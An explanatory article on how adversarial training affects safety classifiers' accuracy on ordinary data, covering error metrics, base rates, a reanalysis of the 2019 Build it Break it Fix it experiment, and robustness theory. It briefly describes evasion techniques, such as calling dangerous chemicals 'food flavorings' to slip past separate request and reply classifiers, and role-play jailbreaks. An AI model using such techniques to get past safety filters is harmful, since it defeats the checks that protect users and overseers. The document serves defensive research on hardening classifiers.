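# How adversarial training can make safety classifiers worse on ordinary data

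## Safety classifiers, training in rounds, and how errors are counted

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a machine-learning model that labels text, such as a user's message to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply, as harmful or safe. AI companies use these classifiers to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and social-media researchers build them to find hate speech. Because some users try hard to get past them, developers often harden a classifier through adversarial training. They collect inputs that fool it, label them correctly, and train it again with those inputs included. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) found in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* that a third round of adversarial training made an offensive-language classifier harder to fool while its score on ordinary offensive messages fell. Whether hardening regularly has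 this effect depends a good deal on how "score" and "ordinary" are defined.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier can read the user's message, the assistant's reply, or both together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at first used one classifier for requests and another for replies. Attackers got past both by having the assistant refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless when read without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tested a single classifier that reads each reply alongside the request while the assistant is still writing. Other classifiers read conversations afterward, such as the one Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built in *Iris Content Guard* to sort logged conversations for human reviewers.

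The effect of a mistake depends on where the classifier is placed. If it checks logs, wrongly flagging a safe conversation takes up a reviewer's time. If it screens requests before they reach an assistant, wrongly flagging a safe request means the user gets a refusal or a response from a weaker model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for example, describes a system that passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

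Many classifiers give each input a score between 0 and 1, and the system flags every input that scores at or above a threshold. The classifier from Ovalle and colleagues gives each text 14 scores, one for each category of harm, and by default flags the text when any score reaches 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more safe text.

The best threshold is not necessarily 0.5. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of guard models in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used models did best at a threshold of around 0.1. Ovalle and colleagues advise each team to choose its own threshold using a labelled sample of its own conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Anthropic deliberately lets its classifiers block some requests that are probably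 benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

If a retrained classifier flags more safe text than its predecessor, it may have become worse at telling harmful text from safe text, or it may be just as good at that but have a more cautious threshold. Fixing a badly placed threshold requires no training.

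### One round of adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input deliberately made so that the classifier gets it wrong, but whose true label is clear to a person. The label needs to be clear because retraining on examples with doubtful labels would teach the classifier noise. Robustness here means how well a classifier performs on adversarial examples.

A round begins with an attack on the current classifier. Dinan and colleagues asked crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier would mark as safe. The workers saw the classifier's verdict at once and had two tries to score each point. The messages needed no separate labelling because they counted only if their writers thought them offensive, so every successful attack was a harmful message that the classifier had missed. The researchers then added nine safe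 messages from another source for each offensive one, and trained a new model on the original data plus the adversarial data from every round so far. In the next round, the workers had to beat both the original model and the newest one.

In dynamic collection, the model under attack changes after every round. The examples change too, because an attack no longer counts once the newest model has learned to catch it. In static collection, the attackers work against one fixed model throughout.

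Programs can do most of the same work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail of Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen. A round begins when staff confirm that a new kind of harmful message is getting through. Language models then write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half benign. For a new category such as gambling, the benign half consists of near misses, for instance text that discourages gambling. The system runs the deployed classifier eight times on each example and keeps every example the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. It then trains a fresh model on the examples kept from all rounds. The new version goes live if its F1, a combined score explained below, reaches 95 on the new threat and drops by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. Ming and colleagues also track six general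 benchmarks from round to round, but the release rule does not include them.

Sangfor's attack data contains safe texts that look harmful, whereas the 2019 attack data contained only offensive messages that the classifier had missed. This difference may affect accuracy on ordinary data. Training on missed harmful messages raises the score of whatever those messages have in common. That will include some surface cues, which are features such as a word or a format that go with harmful examples in training but do not make a text harmful. Training on safe texts that look harmful lowers the score of such cues. Developers can also over-optimise, which means tuning for adversarial examples past the point where results on ordinary data stop improving or fall.

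### Counting errors

Every decision falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a harmful input that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a harmful input that it lets through. A false positive (FP) is a safe input that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a safe input that it leaves alone. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags.
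- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe inputs that the classifier wrongly flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, here always for the harmful class.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all inputs, the share of decisions that are right.

Each of these measures can mislead on its own. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, points out that a classifier can reach high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases. Accuracy is even more misleading where harm is rare. *Do You See What I See?* (2022), a report on automated content analysis, calls it meaningless in most instances when reported on its own.

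Most papers on guard models report F1, which doesn't show whether a classifier tends to miss harmful prompts or block safe ones. Ming and colleagues tested the Sangfor guardrail on role-play jailbreaks, prompts that hide a harmful request inside a fictional scene. Before its first round of updates, the guardrail had an F1 of 84. It caught 97% of the harmful prompts but also blocked 67% of the safe ones. The F1 was still high only because about two thirds of the test prompts were harmful, a share that can be calculated from the other three figures.

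Two classifiers with nearly the same F1 can catch very different shares of harmful requests when false positives have to be kept low. Ovalle and colleagues measured an F1 of 88.8 for their own model on user requests and 88.5 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model. They then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. With those thresholds, their model caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. They used their own benchmark and safety policy, which probably favours their model. But the mechanism they describe is general. A reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so raising the threshold removes many correct flags along with the wrong ones.

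### Why the share of harmful messages matters

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one class of input, so the mix of harmful and safe text does not affect them. Precision depends on the mix heavily. If π is the share of inputs that are harmful, then

Precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful and 999,000 are safe. An adversarial round raises the classifier's recall from 95% to 97% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. The lower half of the table shows the same two versions of the classifier on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe messages.

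| | Before the round | After the round |
|---|---|---|
| **Live service, 0.1% harmful** | | |
| Harmful messages flagged | 950 | 970 |
| Safe messages flagged | 999 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 48.7% | 16.3% |
| F1 | 64.4% | 27.9% |
| Accuracy | 99.895% | 99.498% |
| **Balanced test set** | | |
| Harmful messages flagged | 950 | 970 |
| Safe messages flagged | 1 | 5 |
| Precision | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
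| Accuracy | 97.45% | 98.25% |

On the live service, the classifier caught 20 more harmful messages after the training round but raised 3,996 more false alarms, and five in six of its flags are now wrong. On the balanced test set, F1 and accuracy both rose, and the only sign of the problem was four more safe messages wrongly flagged, a difference that chance alone could produce. Accuracy on the live service is hardly more useful, since a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9% and beat both versions.

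The same problem arose in computer security long before it arose with chatbots. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* considered a system that searches computer logs for break-ins, where one record in 50,000 belongs to an attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of attacks at that same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. When harm is rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall.

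The 0.1% in the example is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Operators seldom know such shares exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible shares.

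A worse classifier and a moved threshold would produce the same table. To tell them apart, one can raise the retrained version's threshold until its false positive rate is back at 0.1%, then measure its recall. If recall is still 95% or more, the round did no damage and the threshold was set too low. If recall has dropped to, say, 88%, the new version is worse at separating harmful from safe text, at least near the false positive rate the service needs. This test requires the classifier's scores, not just its verdicts.

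### Three claims about ordinary data

The claim that adversarial training hurts ordinary accuracy may mean any of three things, each of which needs a different comparison: the classifier stops improving on ordinary data, it gets worse than its earlier version, or it falls behind a classifier given the same amount of ordinary data.

Researchers can show that a classifier has stopped improving by running every version on the same ordinary test set and finding the round after which the score stays level. This is the mildest of the claims, and the plateau may not be a problem, since a score also levels off when the only errors left are on items that human labellers disagree about.

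Showing that a classifier got worse after a round of training requires comparing the versions before and after on the same items, preferably at the same false positive rate, and checking that the drop is larger than the noise. The noise can be large. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports repeated evaluations of several guard models with different random seeds. Across six established benchmarks, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.5 and 1.9 points for LlamaGuard3 and between 5 and 11 points for ShieldGemma. These figures cover only repeated testing of a finished model. Retraining adds more variation, so a drop of a point or two between two single training runs is weak evidence that the classifier got worse.

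Showing that a hardened classifier has fallen behind requires a control, which is a second classifier with the same design and starting data, trained on an equal number of new examples that people wrote with no model to fool. Dinan and colleagues made one by giving crowdworkers the same definition of offensive but no classifier to beat. A hardened classifier can gain two points on ordinary data and still score below a control that gained four, in which case the developers gave up two points of possible improvement for robustness. If both classifiers score below the earlier version on ordinary data, the likely cause is that the new data came from a different source, and the attacks may not have contributed.

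An operator mainly needs the before-and-after comparison to decide whether to release a new version, but a team deciding how to spend its next labelling budget needs the control.

### Four kinds of ordinary test data

An ordinary test set is one that people collected without trying to fool any model. These sets contain very different kinds of material, and a classifier can get worse on one kind while performing about the same on another.

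Developers train the first version of a classifier on the original dataset and hold back a portion for testing. Dinan and colleagues started with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and set aside a tenth of them. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples come from the same source as the original training data. It favours the first version, which trained only on that data, so adding almost any new training data may slightly lower a later version's score.

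Freshly collected ordinary data is new data gathered for a particular study. In the 2019 experiment, it was the offensive messages that crowdworkers wrote without trying to fool a classifier. These are fairly comparable to the adversarial examples because the same kind of writer produced them under nearly the same instructions. However, the crowdworkers still wrote them on request, and the researchers chose the proportion of safe text.

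Live traffic contains harmful and harmless posts in their real proportions. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day and found that on average 0.7% were hateful. They scored detection models by average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. The models averaged 87.2% on short sentences written to test known difficulties, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of that drop occurs because average precision falls when harmful posts are rarer, even if the classifier is just as good at telling them from harmless ones. *NaijaHate* (2024) puts the share of hateful posts at 31% in English hate-speech datasets and 0.16% on Nigerian Twitter. Another part of the drop occurs because the models confused offensive posts with hateful ones. About a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets were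 offensive but not hateful.

Labelling live traffic is expensive. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, a sample of 20,000 contains only about 140 hateful ones, which makes a small change in recall hard to measure. Companies therefore often report the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. Cunningham and colleagues found a rate of 0.05% when they ran their final system on a month of real traffic. False alarms were therefore at most 0.05% of that traffic, but the flag rate doesn't measure recall. Data from a live service also isn't always ordinary. Ming and colleagues drew test sets from production traffic to cover threats that their guardrail had been missing, so these sets test known weaknesses.

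Data from other domains means public benchmarks that other people built from different sources, using different rules about what counts as harmful. When Ovalle and colleagues had two language models check ten such test sets against their own safety policy, both models rejected the original label on about 16% of the items. A classifier that followed that policy perfectly would be marked wrong on all of those items.

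## The 2019 offensive-language experiment

Dinan and colleagues, a team at Facebook AI Research, wanted a classifier that could detect offensive messages even when people tried to evade it. To test whether attacks make better training data than ordinary messages, they trained two series of classifiers on equal amounts of data, one on attacks and the other on ordinary messages. The series trained on attacks became much harder to fool. On ordinary messages, the two series scored almost the same for two rounds, but their scores diverged in the third.

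The paper only briefly explains why the hardened classifier failed to improve in the third round, saying this was "likely due to being too optimized for adversarial tasks". The figures in the paper's appendix are enough to test that explanation but not to settle it.

### Two series of classifiers

The starting classifier, A0, was a version of BERT, a small pretrained language model that researchers can adapt to classify text. Dinan and colleagues trained it on about 115,000 comments from the Wikipedia Toxic Comments dataset, where roughly one comment in ten is offensive. It reached an F1 of 83.4 on comments held out from training, compared with 71.4 for a simpler model that averages numerical representations of words.

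The researchers then ran three rounds of attack, each gathering 1,000 offensive messages that had fooled both A0 and the newest classifier. A message counted as offensive if it would not be okay to send in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. They trained A1 on the Wikipedia comments plus the first round's messages, then added the second round's messages for A2 and the third round's for A3.

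For the control, crowdworkers wrote another 3,000 offensive messages without trying to fool a classifier. The researchers split these into three batches in the order they arrived, and trained S1, S2 and S3 on one, two and three batches, again along with the Wikipedia comments.

The safe messages in both series were small talk from ConvAI2, a collection of conversations in which pairs of strangers discuss their interests. Two crowdworkers checked that each one was safe. Each round or batch had nine safe messages for every offensive one and 10,000 messages in total, with 8,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for testing. The ordinary test set and the adversarial test set therefore each contain 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones.

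### What the attackers wrote

Fooling the classifier became harder each round. In the first round, 74% of the messages that workers tried got past A0. In the second, 31% got past both A0 and A1, and in the third, 18% got past A0 and A2. The third round of training data therefore came from the narrow set of messages that the classifier still missed after two rounds of adversarial training.

The attacks also used different language from ordinary offensive messages. About 18% of ordinary offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of first-round attacks and 1.2% of third-round attacks. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary offensive messages and 9.8% of third-round attacks. When annotators read 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which, they found that the attacks contained more figurative language and more often required some knowledge of the world to understand.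 One attack used the image of snakes hiding in the grass, which contains no offensive words.

This suggests a plausible way for hardening to cause false alarms. A classifier trained on ordinary insults can rely on swear words, which almost never occur in small talk about hobbies. To catch the attacks, it has to flag messages made of everyday words, some of which will also turn up in safe small talk. "Not" could easily become a surface cue of this kind. Dinan and colleagues reported only totals, so their paper doesn't show whether the false alarms contained such words.

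After the third round, A3 was hard to fool with single messages. The workers then attacked it within conversations, where a reply can be offensive only because of what came before it. One worker answered a partner who loved reading with "reading the menu doesnt count". In this setting, 77% of the messages got past both A0 and A3.

### The scores

The table gives F1 for the offensive class on all three test sets.

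| Test set | A0 | S1 | S2 | S3 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Adversarial messages | 0.0 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 67.6 |

On ordinary messages, A3 scored 1.6 points below A2 and 4.3 points below S3. About half of the 4.3-point gap came from S3's improvement over S2, and most of the rest came from A3's drop from A2. A3 still scored more than 15 points above A0. An operator who replaced A0 with A3 would therefore have improved on this test, but by less than if the classifier had been trained on the same number of ordinary messages instead of adversarial ones.

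On the Wikipedia comments, which are in-distribution for A0, hardening did lower the score below its starting point, by 5.4 points. The control series' score also fell, but only by 1.3 points by the third batch, and it was rising again while the hardened series' score kept falling. New data from a different source may therefore account for roughly a quarter of A3's loss on Wikipedia.

A0 scored zero on the adversarial test because the test included only attacks that A0 had missed. For the same reason, A1 scored zero on second-round attacks and A2 on third-round attacks. The rise from 55.5 for A2 to 67.6 for A3 comes entirely from third-round messages, which Dinan and colleagues had selected because A2 missed them. A3 scored slightly below A2 on attacks from the first round (78.2 against 79.0) and the second (62.1 against 64.4).

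The comparison with S3 is fairer because nobody had attacked S3. S3 was still at some disadvantage, because it shared A0's Wikipedia training data and probably some of A0's weaknesses.

### Rebuilding the error counts

F1 alone doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives changed. The message counts below, which the paper doesn't report, are calculated from the precision and recall in its appendix and the known sizes of the test sets.

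| Classifier | Ordinary offensive messages caught (of 300) | Safe messages flagged (of 2,700) | Precision on ordinary messages | Attacks caught (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 174 | 37 | 82.5% | 0 |
| S1 | 229 | 21 | 91.6% | 51 |
| S2 | 251 | 34 | 88.1% | 88 |
| S3 | 256 | 26 | 90.8% | 86 |
| A1 | 256 | 61 | 80.8% | 92 |
| A2 | 267 | 59 | 81.9% | 138 |
| A3 | 275 | 82 | 77.0% | 195 |

There is only one column for safe messages because each classifier's false alarms come out the same on both tests, round by round. Almost certainly the two tests used the same safe messages. (Anyone repeating the calculation should know that the appendix prints A2's and A3's recall on the combined attacks, 46.0 and 65.0, in the row for precision. Their precision was about 70%.)

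A3 caught more of the ordinary offensive messages than any other classifier in the experiment, 8 more than A2 and 19 more than S3. It scored lower because it also flagged more safe messages, 23 more than A2 and 56 more than S3. The same thing happened on the Wikipedia data, where recall rose from 81.5% for A0 to 86.1% for A3 but precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, which means A3 raised about two and a half times as many false alarms as A0.

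False alarms would matter more in most real services than they did in this test, where one message in ten was offensive. If only one message in a hundred were offensive and the error rates stayed the same, about 47% of S3's flags would be correct, compared with about 23% of A3's.

### How much of the difference could be chance

Dinan and colleagues reported one score for the best classifier at each stage of each series, without repeated runs, so two kinds of chance variation could have affected the scores.

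The first source of random error is the choice of test messages. With 300 offensive and 2,700 safe messages, each F1 score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the difference between two classifiers' scores has a standard error of at most about 2 points. The 1.6-point drop from A2 to A3 is smaller than those 2 points, while the 4.3-point gap between A3 and S3 is about twice as large as them. A3 also raised 82 false alarms to S3's 26, a gap more than five times its standard error. On the much larger Wikipedia test, S3 led A3 by a similar 4 points, which is about four standard errors.

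Random variation between training runs is harder to judge. Dinan and colleagues did train their conversation classifiers five times each, and the standard deviation of F1 for the BERT models ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 points. Those models did a harder task and scored much lower, so the single-message classifiers probably varied less. Even so, two single runs could easily differ by 1.6 points. Random variation is much less likely to explain the difference in false alarms between the two series, because every hardened classifier produced more (59 to 82) than every control (21 to 34).

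The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the third round made the classifier worse than it was after the second, but much stronger evidence that the hardened classifier performed worse than its control.

Contrary to the overall result, A3 outscored S3 on the third batch of ordinary messages, 87.5 to 84.7. A3 caught 91 of the 100 offensive messages, against 80 for S3, but raised 17 false alarms against 9. The hardened series also improved with each round on this batch, from 85.0 to 86.7 to 87.5. The batches differ only in when workers wrote the messages. The last group of writers may have been less blatant, since A0 and all three control classifiers caught fewer of their offensive messages than of any other group's. If so, hardening helps on ordinary messages that resemble the attacks, and the overall result depends on how many of those the test contains. With only 100 offensive messages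 in a batch, chance could also explain much of A3's lead.

### A moved threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold also makes it catch more harmful messages and flag more safe ones. After training each classifier, Dinan and colleagues adjusted its final bias, a constant added to every message's score. Raising this constant has the same effect on the verdicts as lowering the threshold.

The researchers chose the bias that gave each classifier the highest F1 on held-out tuning data. For the control classifiers (S1 to S3), this was the same kind of data as the ordinary test, but for the hardened classifiers (A1 to A3), it was adversarial. The hardened classifiers were therefore tested on ordinary data with thresholds set for a harder task.

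A harder task calls for a lower threshold. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1. The reason is short. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × TP / (number flagged + number harmful).

Flagging one more message that has probability p of being harmful adds, on average, 2p to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the classifier should stop flagging messages once p falls to F1/2.

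The paper doesn't report the tuning scores, but the test scores can roughly stand in for them. S3's F1 of 88.0 on ordinary messages then implies a threshold of 0.44, and A3's 67.6 on attacks implies 0.34. A3 would have flagged messages to which it gave only a 34% chance of being offensive. That threshold is right for attacks, but most offensive messages in an ordinary test are obvious and score high. The messages between 0.34 and 0.44 are therefore mostly safe, and flagging them lowers precision more than it raises recall.

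The counts are consistent with this. A3 caught more ordinary offensive messages than A2, more first-round attacks (86 against 81) and more second-round attacks (59 against 57), but it also flagged more safe messages in every round. If A3 had become so specialised in attacks that it could no longer recognise ordinary offensive messages, it should have missed more of them than A2.

The formula explains the gap between the two series better than it explains the drop from A2 to A3. A2's tuning data covered two rounds of attacks, and its F1 on the corresponding test messages was about 72, which implies a threshold of 0.36. The change from 0.36 to 0.34 is small. But F1 changes little near its peak, so a bias tuned on only two or three hundred offensive messages can differ somewhat from the best value by chance. BERT's scores may also not have been accurate probabilities.

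A difference in threshold cannot explain all of the results. A1 and S3 both caught 256 of the 300 ordinary offensive messages, but A1 raised 61 false alarms and S3 raised 26. At that level of recall, A1 was worse at telling offensive ordinary messages from inoffensive ones. It had also seen only a third as much new data as S3, so the comparison doesn't show whether the kind of data or the amount was responsible. On Wikipedia, A1 and S2 had nearly the same recall (84.3% and 84.1%) and precision (78.6% and 78.4%), so one round of attacks had done no more damage there than two batches of ordinary messages.

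Dinan and colleagues also used the same data to tune how often training drew on Wikipedia comments rather than new messages. The best proportion for catching attacks may have included fewer Wikipedia comments, which would have given A3 less training on ordinary comments. This would have changed what the classifier learned, and adjusting the threshold later would not undo it. The paper doesn't give the proportions they chose.

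"Too optimized for adversarial tasks" could thus mean three things. Training on the attacks may have led the classifier to treat harmless everyday words as signs of offensive language, the tuning may have reduced how much ordinary data it was trained on, or the tuning may have lowered its threshold for flagging text. Only the threshold can be fixed without retraining.

### What rescoring would show

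Comparing the classifiers at equal recall would help separate these explanations. One would raise A3's threshold until it caught 256 of the 300 ordinary offensive messages, as S3 did, and count the safe messages it still flagged. If it flagged about 26, the two classifiers would be equally good on ordinary messages, and the 2019 gap would be due to where the threshold was set. If it flagged about 60, as with A1, A3 would be worse at telling ordinary offensive messages from safe ones. A count in the thirties would be weak evidence either way, because chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

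The same comparison works for A2 and A3 at A2's recall. If A3 flagged about 59 safe messages while catching 267 offensive ones, the third round did no damage.

The robustness result needs the same check, because S3 was tested on the attacks with a threshold set for ordinary messages. Lowering the threshold until S3 raised 82 false alarms would make the comparison with A3 fair. S3 would surely then catch more than 86 of the 300 attacks, but probably not 195. On third-round attacks, S3 caught 8 of 100 and A3 caught 50, and the lower threshold would have to close most of that gap.

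None of this needs new data, because Dinan and colleagues released their messages and code. They also released a trained classifier, but it was trained on both ordinary messages and attacks, so it can't replace either A3 or S3. Anyone rescoring the experiment would have to retrain both series, preferably several times each, which is a small job with a model the size of BERT.

### Later work on the same data

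Several teams have reused these messages. They mostly tested a different arrangement, in which one classifier trains on ordinary messages and attacks together.

The released classifier was the first example. According to ParlAI's *Model Zoo*, the catalogue of models for the team's research software, it has a recall of 78.3% and a precision of 83.3% on the adversarial test. That means it caught more attacks than A3 (235 against 195) and raised fewer false alarms (47 against 82). But it also started from a model pretrained on Reddit conversations, so the added ordinary messages may explain only part of the improvement.

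In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), the same team (Xu, Ju and colleagues) trained two sizes of classifier on the Wikipedia comments, the ordinary messages and the attacks. The table compares them with the 2019 classifiers.

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (2019) | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| A3 (2019) | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |
| 256 million parameters (2020) | 85.0 | 90.7 | 80.4 |
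| 622 million parameters (2020) | 84.8 | 95.1 | 85.9 |

Both new classifiers beat S3 on ordinary messages and A3 on attacks, so a classifier can do well on both. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2019 classifiers to better pretraining, assuming the training sets were the same. Their table lists A3 as trained on ordinary messages too, but the 2019 paper describes it as trained only on Wikipedia comments and attacks. The comparison therefore involves changes in both pretraining and training data, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

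Xu and colleagues also added an adversarial dataset, made by asking people to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. The larger classifier's F1 on the new attacks rose from 60.7 to 80.8, but fell by 1.5 points on both Wikipedia and the ordinary messages, and by 2.0 on the 2019 attacks. These declines are again small differences between single runs, but all three suggest that the added data made the classifier slightly worse on the other test sets.

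In *Robust Safety Classifier for Large Language Models*, an outside team (Kim, Derakhshan and Harris, 2023) trained a much smaller model, a 66-million-parameter relative of BERT, on both kinds of message and several other datasets. It scored 86.1 on the ordinary test and 79.7 on the adversarial one, better than A3 on both and a little below S3 on the ordinary test. A3's low scores therefore can't be explained by BERT's size alone.

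In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) used PaLM, a 62-billion-parameter Google language model. They left the model unchanged and trained only a short sequence of numbers placed in front of each message. With 2,000 examples, it reached an F1 of 95 on ordinary messages and 91 on attacks, averaged over three runs. This largely rules out the idea that the attacks were too ambiguous to learn from, since no classifier could score 91 if the labels were mostly noise. But Mozes and colleagues tuned separately for each test and did not report how the version tuned on attacks performed on ordinary messages, which is the result needed to answer the 2019 question.

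None of these papers repeats the original comparison between equal amounts of data gathered with and without attacks. They show that A3's fall was avoidable, but they don't isolate its cause.

Research on natural language inference, a related task, suggests that keeping ordinary data in the training set matters. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some of the 2019 team also worked on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), which collected three rounds of examples that fooled models. Adding these examples to the ordinary training data did not lower scores on the two standard test sets, SNLI and MNLI.

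*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023), a later paper from another group, reports a clear loss of accuracy on the same tests. After its base model was trained on the first of those adversarial rounds, accuracy on that round's examples rose from 21% to 44%, but accuracy fell from 90% to 82% on SNLI and from 86% to 77% on MNLI. The two results are compatible if the second model was no longer being trained on ordinary examples by then. A3 falls between the two cases because its training data still included old Wikipedia comments, but every new offensive message in it had been written to fool a classifier.

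## Theory of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy

Most research on whether hardening necessarily reduces accuracy on ordinary data has used images, where an attacker changes every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to notice. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers proposed several causes for the loss. Some attributed it to the data, which would make it unavoidable, and others to a shortage of training examples or to the training method. Some of these causes also apply to text. Two more causes follow from short calculations, one of which reproduces the pattern of errors in the 2019 experiment.

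### Ordinary risk and worst-case risk

Let x be an input, y its true label, and θ the numbers inside the classifier that training adjusts. The loss L(x, y; θ) measures how wrong the classifier is on that input. Ordinary risk is the average loss over inputs from some source, where E stands for the average:

Ordinary risk = E[ L(x, y; θ) ]

For worst-case risk, an attacker may add to each input any change δ from a permitted set Δ, and picks the most damaging one:

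Worst-case risk = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

With images, Δ usually contains every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount ε. Making no change is also allowed, so worst-case risk is never lower than ordinary risk. Adversarial training looks for the θ with the lowest worst-case risk, which makes it a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

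Training alternates between the two parts. It moves each training image a few small steps in the direction that raises the loss most, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered images. Repeated rounds of attack on a safety classifier are a slower version of this process, in which crowdworkers do the maximising and retraining does the minimising. But crowdworkers find only some of the attacks that work, and they write new messages instead of altering given ones.

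### An example where the cost is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature of the input equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

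With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03 in the right direction and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than three standard deviations below its mean. A classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class (a tiny change compared with the features' spread of 1), their average centres on 0.03 in the wrong direction and accuracy drops to about 0.1%. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so no shift smaller than 1 can change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a common kind of linear classifier, ordinary training produces the fragile solution and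 adversarial training produces the robust one. The robust one is therefore about 4.9 points less accurate on ordinary data.

Combining the features differently doesn't avoid the problem. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is e, its accuracy under this attack is at most 19e. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore get at most 19% of attacked inputs right, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can get at most 76% right.

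The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the features disagree. If the two classes are harmful and safe, about 5% of ordinary safe inputs have a reliable feature that points to harmful and weak features that point to safe, because the reliable feature is wrong 5% of the time. After the attack, 95% of harmful inputs have the same combination. The classifier can't tell the two groups apart, even with more training data, so it must treat them alike, and the attacked group is 19 times as large.

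The effect of adversarial training was less uniform on real images. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added examples, the gain shrank and then became a loss.

### Splitting robust error in two

An attacked classifier can fail on an input for two reasons. It may have been wrong before the attack, or it may have been right but so close to its decision boundary, where the verdict changes, that a permitted change pushes the input across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this as

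Robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the ordinary error rate. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" (Zhang et al., 2019) illustrates the conflict with a line divided into segments of width ε, labeled alternately negative and positive. The best ordinary classifier labels every point correctly, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker who can move points by up to ε can make it misclassify all of them. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but attacks can't increase its error.

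Their training method, TRADES, minimises a sum of two losses:

(loss on the unaltered input) + (1/λ) × (largest difference between the outputs for the altered and unaltered input)

The weight 1/λ sets how much robustness counts. Zhang and colleagues tested two weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The errors in the last two columns are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

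| Weight 1/λ | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

A network of the same design without any defence reached 95.29% accuracy on ordinary images, so even the lower weight reduced accuracy by 6.7 points. Raising the weight from 1 to 6 reduced boundary error by 11.2 points and increased natural error by 3.7 points.

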